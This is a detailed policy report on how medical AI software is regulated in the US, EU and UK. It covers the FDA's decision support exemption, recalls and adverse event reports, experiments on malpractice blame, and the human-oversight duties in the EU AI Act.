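The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell this exempt software to hospitals without the FDA's permission. The exemption depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. A program that suggests drugs from a treatment guideline is usually exempt, but software that draws boxes on a colonoscopy video is a device because it analyses images.

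### The four criteria

To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these conditions.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
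4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA (2026) interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by listing the information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed from and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should present the relevant patient information with each recommendation it makes and note anything missing.

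Two of the FDA's examples show how this disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient. The cancer program is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, explains the ranking and points out the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device, even if it is just as accurate, because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best matches.

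The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends, so a program could still be exempt even if a doctor chose the first cancer drug on its list every time without opening any of the studies. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally expect evidence that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The exemption is thus based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the advice will do so and judge it for themselves. In the experiments on explanations, clinicians often followed a biased model even when a heat map showed what it was relying on, and reading several study reports takes much longer than glancing at a heat map.

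### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without first asking for public comment.

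The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that such software failed the third criterion because it gave a specific answer instead of a list of options. It treated a risk score for a particular disease the same way. Under the new guidance, a specific answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says such software can now qualify as a non-device, which goes further than the guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules, since it has not changed its reading of the law.

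The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where the leniency ends.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA treats as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart attacks and similar events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| One suitable antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same, but also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
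| Conservative care or a surgeon for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| A draft report with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | The same, but also analysing the image |

The guidance leaves a wide gap between an event in the next 24 hours and one at an unspecified future time. Covington, another law firm, says the FDA has also not explained how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its own product needs review.

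The rules on images and signals barely changed. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Vital signs from separate appointments are generally not a pattern, but the FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as one.

Software for urgent decisions also remains a device, but the FDA has moved most of its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. It now argues that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. National Law Review noted that some of the old wording remained under the third criterion and suspected an oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, probably to fix this.

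The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It says people over-rely on automated suggestions more in urgent situations because they cannot adequately consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency's only source for this is a 2004 aerospace paper, and that physicians routinely make urgent decisions. The source is thin, but later medical experiments support the general concern about over-reliance.

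The experiments give less support to the idea that urgency is what makes relying on software dangerous. In the pathology experiment, automation bias was equally frequent with and without a countdown, although participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse when the advice was wrong. If clinicians over-rely on software even when they have time to think, the FDA's distinction exempts some software that clinicians will not check.

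The guidance contains little about language models. It mentions AI techniques as one of several methods a developer might describe, but Covington notes that it does not explain how medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. An assistant like the one in Kenya reads typed notes, so it would probably meet the first two criteria. It is less clear whether it would meet the fourth. It can cite a guideline for an officer to look up, but a description of the model's training would hardly help the officer judge a single answer.

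### A sepsis alarm, a mammogram reader and a drug suggestion

The next table applies the criteria to three products, following the FDA's own examples.

| | Sepsis alarm | Mammogram reader | List of cholesterol drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met, unless it analyses frequent readings | Not met | Met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met, with the same exception | Not met | Met |
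| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Not met, as it raises a specific alarm | Not met, as it gives a specific finding | Met |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Not met, as the decision is urgent | Makes no difference | Met if the software shows its basis |
| Result | Device | Device | Exempt |

The FDA considers software that reads mammograms a device because it analyses an image, even if it explains every mark perfectly. It also treats sepsis alarms as devices, including those that use only ordinary laboratory results and diagnoses. These are views on kinds of software, not rulings on particular products.

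The drug program takes a patient's cholesterol levels and demographics from the record and lists suitable drugs for the doctor to consider. If it names the guideline, shows how the patient fits it and lists any missing information, a doctor can check the advice in a minute or two. The fourth criterion makes most sense for this kind of program and less sense for a long-term risk score. A doctor can confirm that the patient smokes and has high blood pressure, but only results from many similar patients can show whether those facts add up to a 12% risk or a 6% one.

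### The case for lighter rules and the case against

Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, accused the FDA of holding back useful software by adding conditions not in the law. The guidance's strictness about software that gives a single recommendation seemed to rest partly on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. Where only one treatment was appropriate, developers apparently still had to list others. The extra options give the doctor no real choice, and a hurried doctor might pick one of them.

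The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger describe the old disclosure requirements as virtually impossible to meet, particularly for companies with trade secrets. They also consider the FDA's past treatment of low-risk software too conservative. In its new guidance, the FDA accepts a summary at a level of detail that suits the user and warns against information overload. That seems sensible, since doctors are unlikely to read a long technical description during an appointment.

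But they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A company can publish encouraging validation figures that do not hold at other hospitals, as happened with the first Epic sepsis model. The new guidance still recommends describing validation studies, but the FDA does not check exempt software's studies before sale. Hospitals have to find the problem themselves, and few seem to track accuracy well enough to do so.

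The case for lighter rules is therefore stronger for guideline lists and drug-interaction warnings than for risk scores. A clinician can check a list against a source independent of the software, but can check a risk score only against their own impression.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers some of the software that the FDA does not regulate. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified electronic health records to disclose standard facts about the predictive tools they supply, whether or not the tools are devices. These facts include each tool's intended use, its training data and any external validation. A hospital can learn from them that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor or takes its labels from billing codes. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement. If it is dropped, hospitals would have to obtain the same facts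 through their contracts with developers.

### Clearance, updates and monitoring after sale

The FDA cleared nearly all the devices on its AI list through the 510(k) route, in which the developer compares its software with an older device that need not use AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices cite earlier devices without AI features (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). He does not think the traditional approach can ensure that AI devices are safe and effective.

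The FDA may ask for accuracy tests, and for some software it asks for studies in which clinicians read cases with and without the software. But clearance without a trial on patients, like the exemption, often leaves open whether clinicians in ordinary practice will catch the software's mistakes.

A developer normally needs new clearance for an update that makes a significant change to a device. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes future changes, how it will test them and the standard the new version must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release those changes without a new application. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices at the end of 2024.

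The protection depends on what the plan measures. A plan that required only an equal or better AUROC would have allowed the update to the Swedish trial's breast screening software, even though the update lowered the scores of some cancers. Such a plan would also have missed any change in how radiologists respond to the scores, because detecting that requires a test with people.

Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and clinicians can report them voluntarily. This reporting works best for failures that somebody notices and connects with the software. If a radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, the cancer may be found two years later without anyone suspecting the software.

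### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them (6%) were subject to 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The letter counts each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so some of the 182 may stem from the same fault. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the figures.

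The study found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Its lead author, Tinglong Dai, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, though this alone proves little because most AI devices have not. TechTarget reports that most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies. Large companies may sell devices to more hospitals, giving users more chances to find faults, or they may release products too early.

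Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar link among 903 devices. Those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Incorrect use was associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are just compatible with no difference. If this second link is real, it suggests that testing software without its users misses an important source of failure.

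Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also build better products. A low recall rate doesn't prove safety either, because some faults are less obvious than returning scores for the wrong patient. A program that slowly loses accuracy as a hospital's patients change may never prompt a recall.

### The sinus surgery reports

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added AI in 2021. In about three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong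 location for their instruments.

Two patients who had strokes are suing and claim the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent, which sold the system, denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

The rise in reports justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the AI made operations more dangerous. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and users may have become quicker to report problems with it. Comparing the two periods would require the number of operations in each. The alleged failure would still be hard for a surgeon to override. Surgeons rely on navigation because the instrument's position is difficult to see, so they have little to check a wrong position against.

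Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, can duplicate one another and cannot establish blame by themselves. At least 16 reports concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It had attributed some of the incidents to "user confusion", which is also a failure involving both the device and its user.

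The agency has fewer specialists to follow up such reports. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its imaging and software unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides the AI

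In a malpractice suit, jurors may have to decide whether the doctor was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. An AI's correct answer can make a doctor's mistake look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged imaginary radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The table shows the results for a missed bleed in the brain.

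| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

If ten such cases came to trial with these odds, the radiologist would lose five or six without AI and seven or eight after overriding a correct AI alert, even though the mistake was the same in every version. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as "magic". Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

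This gives doctors a legal reason to agree with the software. If a radiologist overrides an alert they think is probably false, there is a small chance of a serious lawsuit in which the alert will be evidence against them. Accepting the alert usually means an extra scan or a second opinion. A radiologist who worries about being sued may therefore accept many alerts they believe are wrong. The Swedish breast screening trial kept its false positives low because radiologists dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings.

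Agreeing with the software can harm patients. For example, a doctor who wrongly accepts an alert for a brain bleed may withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. The juror experiment did not test how jurors would judge that doctor, and it measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behaviour. In the Stanford X-ray experiment, fear of lawsuits could not fully explain how radiologists used the AI.

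### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

Bernstein and his colleagues next tested whether the order of work changes the verdict, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health*. They gave 282 people an imaginary case of a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage.

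Half of the participants considered a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The rest considered one who had read it without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lower figure is close to the one for cases without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

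Participants may have been impressed by the radiologist's independent judgement, or simply by the radiologist looking twice. The experiment did not test two readings without AI, so its results cannot separate these explanations. Participants also answered online, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. According to AJMC, the effect is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

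Two readings correspond to the first oversight point, which here seems to protect a doctor who disagrees with the AI. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk. The record of the first reading could also count against a radiologist who found the bleed and then changed their mind because the AI did not flag it. The experiment did not cover that situation.

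### How the public blames hospitals

Patients may also blame the hospital that chose the software. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible they would hold a hospital for harm to a patient, and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. In the first of two studies, with 299 mostly British participants, the average responsibility rating was 4.67 for a doctor alone, 5.10 for a doctor with AI, and 5.80 for AI alone.

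The second study, with 602 participants, compared three ways of combining doctor and AI, which Cambridge Judge Business School describes as follows. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main work and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an answer and the doctor reviews it or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and actively combines it with the AI's input.

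| | Responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor supervise or review the AI's work did not clearly reduce blame. Interactive collaboration between doctor and AI reduced it almost to the level for a doctor alone. Collaboration also made a complaint less likely, but the difference in legal action compared with AI alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

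The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could present it this way without changing how its doctors work, and the public couldn't easily tell. The ratings are based on a description of the doctor's involvement, so they are not evidence that patients are safer under any of the arrangements.

Doctors and hospitals may face conflicting pressures as a result. Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who overrode a correct alert, but the public blamed a hospital more when AI played a large part in the harm. Doctors don't know whether an alert is correct when they decide whether to accept it. In both sets of experiments, people were more forgiving when the doctor had made an independent judgement, but this takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

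## European Union law that makes human oversight a duty

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and hospitals that use them must appoint people able to do so. For nearly all medical devices, these duties begin on 2 August 2028. European law has no equivalent to the American rule that exempts some software from device review if clinicians can check the basis of its advice.

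### How an X-ray reader becomes high-risk

Suppose a company sells a neural network that marks possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies first. It treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The manufacturer then classifies the device under Rule 11, the rule for software.

| Purpose of the software | Class |
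|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious decline in health or an operation | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or an irreversible decline | III |
| Monitoring the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

The X-ray reader supports diagnosis, so it is at least class IIa. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, which points to class III. But EU guidance on the rule, which regulators revised in June 2025 according to Sobande (2025), also considers how much the decision depends on the software. The manufacturer could therefore argue for a lower class if a radiologist reads every image. If the argument succeeded, the software would get less scrutiny because of a human check that no one had yet tested.

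A notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities have approved for this work. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares that the product complies, without this assessment.

Article 6 of the AI Act builds on this system. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment under them. The X-ray reader meets both conditions. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the EU's device and AI regulators, explains how the two laws fit together. According to OpenRegulatory's commentary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but their device class stays the same. A product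 in class IIa, the second lowest of four, can therefore be high-risk under the AI Act. AI software in class I does not become high-risk by this route, even if doctors rely on it heavily.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the device assessment, so the manufacturer goes through one procedure.

In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This could matter for AI inside an X-ray machine. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises manufacturers to consider how such AI could realistically fail, as well as its stated purpose. The change does not affect the X-ray reader, because it is itself the device and not a component of one.

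### What the manufacturer must make possible

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The manufacturer must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article lists five things the product must enable the person overseeing it to do. The examples in the last column do not come from the law.

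| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Example for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Accuracy figures for each patient group, and a monthly count of alerts |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Practice cases in which the software is wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 30 means |
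| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A draft report that the radiologist can change |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | A switch that removes the marks and restores the ordinary queue |

The two tasks in clause (a) differ greatly in difficulty. A radiologist can read about the software's limits in an afternoon, but monitoring the software takes continuing work. Only the hospital can find out which alerts were correct, even if the manufacturer supplies a display that counts them.

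Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness does not prevent it, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite fault, under-reliance, which was more common among the clinical officers in Kenya. A manufacturer could comply by constantly warning doctors about over-trust, which could lead them to reject more correct advice.

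Clause (c) is demanding because a score can be hard to interpret even when the manual defines it. The radiologists in the Stanford experiment, for example, often misused the AI's intermediate probabilities. A manufacturer that took the clause seriously would test whether users draw the right conclusion from a score.

Clause (d) is easy to meet if a radiologist writes every report. It is harder if the software clears normal X-rays by itself, because nobody sees the image and so nobody can override the result. The phrase "in any particular situation" suggests that a person must be able to intervene in each case. But the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a manufacturer could argue that checking a sample of cleared images is enough, and the wording does not settle the question.

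To stop the software safely, as clause (e) requires, a hospital needs a way to switch it off and enough doctors who are still skilled at doing the work without it. If a hospital has cut its radiology staff because the software clears 40% of X-rays, switching it off will create a backlog.

### What the hospital must do

The AI Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer, which is different from the "user" in device law. GMP Publishing says the regulators' questions and answers address this distinction. For the X-ray reader, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user, so Article 26 puts its duties on the hospital.

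| Task | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the software | States them in the instructions | Follows the instructions |
| Override | Makes it possible | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Input data | States what the software needs | Ensures that the data it controls are suitable |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance | Watches the system in use and informs the manufacturer of problems |
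| Logs | Makes the software record events | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| A risk to patients | Corrects or withdraws the product | Suspends use and informs the manufacturer and the authorities |

The requirement for authority would have been relevant in the Thai eye clinics, where nurses could not declare a rejected photograph normal. The requirement for "support" is vaguer. It might include time, but Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many images a radiologist may have to check in an hour. A hospital could appoint a competent radiologist with full authority to override the software and still give them ten seconds per image. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed care leaves clinicians little opportunity for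 careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may also be too short. By the time doctors diagnose an interval cancer, a hospital that kept its logs only that long may no longer be able to check what the software showed on the mammogram.

These provisions give patients few rights. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It does not require a hospital to tell patients that it uses the X-ray reader, though national law may.

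Manufacturers and hospitals already have a separate duty to promote AI literacy. Article 4 originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and trained, so the weaker rule matters most for other staff and for software that is not high-risk.

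### The dates after the Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. It left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| How the system becomes high-risk | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Product law listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

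The X-ray reader falls in the second row. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical software may fall in both, because Annex III includes systems for sorting emergency patients. A program that ranks people arriving at an emergency department could also be a class IIa device. The Omnibus requires such a product to follow the device procedure for its assessment but sets no special date for it, so the manufacturer would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

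Products already on sale before the high-risk requirements take effect in August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the company sells its first X-ray reader in July 2028, it could keep selling the same model after August without meeting the requirements. The exemption covers operators, a term that includes hospitals, so a hospital using that model would not have the Article 26 duties either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is not obvious which public hospitals count as authorities.

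This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. A frozen model avoids the unexpected effects of updates like the one that lowered the scores of some cancers in the Norwegian data, but it cannot adapt when scanners and patients change.

The manufacturer's duties could still shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers may skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because device law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 is in that range. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use and to consider users' training and working conditions, but it does not mention automation bias, so equal protection would be hard to show for clause (b). The Commission cannot use this power to relax the hospital's duties under Article 26, which is outside the range.

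### The attempt to move devices out of the high-risk rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), a bill published on 16 December to revise the device regulations, would go further by moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would instead have to take those requirements into account when it adopted detailed rules under device law.

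In March 2026 the European Parliament supported moving every law in Section A to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep devices under both laws. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, reports that the Council's position prevailed. Negotiators agreed in early May to leave devices in Section A, and the Omnibus moved only machinery. Gleiss Lutz concludes that the broad exemption for devices will not happen. The separate bill to revise the device regulations was still before Parliament in March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Lawmakers could in principle reopen the question there, though they have only just rejected the idea.

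Changes to device classes could have a similar effect without mentioning AI. If lawmakers moved a type of software from class IIa to class I, it would usually no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk under Article 6 unless Annex III covered it.

Manufacturers argue that two sets of rules for one product cause duplication. BVMed, the German manufacturers' association, called Section B a more coherent solution because the Commission could write the relevant AI requirements into device law. It also asked for at least 24 months to adjust. Patient and consumer advocates feared that the change would weaken protections. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that go with it, since the replacement rules would depend on later decisions with no guaranteed date or content.

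Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, thinks the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do, because the same requirements would have moved into device law. That assumes the Commission would have copied them fully and on time. For machinery, the Omnibus requires equivalent rules to apply by 2 August 2028. But Gleiss Lutz, describing the device bill, mentions only a weaker duty to take the AI requirements into account, so the campaigners' concern about timing seems justified.

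The effect on hospitals would probably have been larger. Article 26 does not apply to Section B products, and it is not on the list of requirements that the Commission must copy into machinery law. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so a move to Section B could have removed the hospital's duty to assign competent people with authority to override the software, even if every requirement for the manufacturer had remained.

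Keeping devices in Section A also has a drawback. Team-NB warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. If too few obtain it in time, useful new products and improvements to existing ones could reach patients late.

### Evidence that oversight works

A manufacturer can probably meet much of Article 14 on paper by providing clear instructions, a warning about automation bias, an editable report and an off switch. Whether people then oversee the software "effectively" depends on their behaviour, and the article does not specify how many wrong results they have to catch.

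Standards might eventually define a test, but they are late, which the European Union gave as one reason for postponing the duties. The regulators' questions and answers cover human oversight, but they are meant to explain how two laws fit together. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Article 14, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the list of topics. The problem also exists outside Europe. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

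A convincing test would give radiologists a mixture of correct and wrong results and measure their responses to both. Suppose the X-ray software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images and radiologists accept 30% of its wrong results, leaving 15 errors. If they also reject 2% of the 950 correct results, they add 19 errors, for a total of 34, and oversight has removed about a third of the software's errors. If they reject 4% of the correct results, they add 38, and the total of 53 is worse than the software alone. A manufacturer that reported only how many wrong results radiologists caught would give the same figure in both cases. The test should also include radiologists working without the software, because a hospital needs to know whether the software improves on current practice.

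Ordinary use produces too few dangerous errors for such a test. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the software misses one in ten of those, it takes about 40,000 images to collect 40 misses. Researchers can instead collect 40 past misses and show them to radiologists within days. Even then, if radiologists accepted the software's wrong result in 12 of the 40, the true share could plausibly be between about 18% and 45%.

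Radiologists who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do on a busy shift. A hospital could reduce this problem by mixing old X-rays with known answers into the normal workload and attaching wrong software results to some of them. It would need safeguards to keep the test images out of patients' records, and the extra reading would take time.

Manufacturers could include a test like this in the usability testing they already do under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices. They already observe whether intended users can operate a device safely, and could add cases in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The standard sets no pass mark for overrides, but a notified body could still ask for the results and judge whether they support the claim of effective oversight.

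### The United Kingdom's proposals

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where AI devices come under older device rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced the commission's recommendations on 10 September. They are not law, and the government has not yet responded.

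The commission recommends authorising new AI models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation after showing that the model works safely. This could produce evidence about overrides in real care, which assessments before sale often lack. However, the results might be too favourable, because clinicians are likely to check a product more carefully during a trial than after two years without problems.

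Monitoring would continue throughout a device's life, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers, including fines. The public could search for safety information about individual devices. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as class I, and that some may need more scrutiny. In the EU, Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher.

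Doctors' concerns about oversight are more visible in these proposals than in the European dispute over Section A. The commission, whose chair and deputy chair are practising doctors, wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to divide responsibility clearly, so that frontline staff do not carry all of it once the software is in use. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the support for monitoring and said it would give doctors confidence to use AI tools. The commission also wants the MHRA to guide manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people work with a device, during design and testing. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, supported this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such guidance could include tests in which the device gives wrong advice, which would bring it close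 to what Article 14 requires.

The Health Foundation carried out research for the commission. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, says the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.
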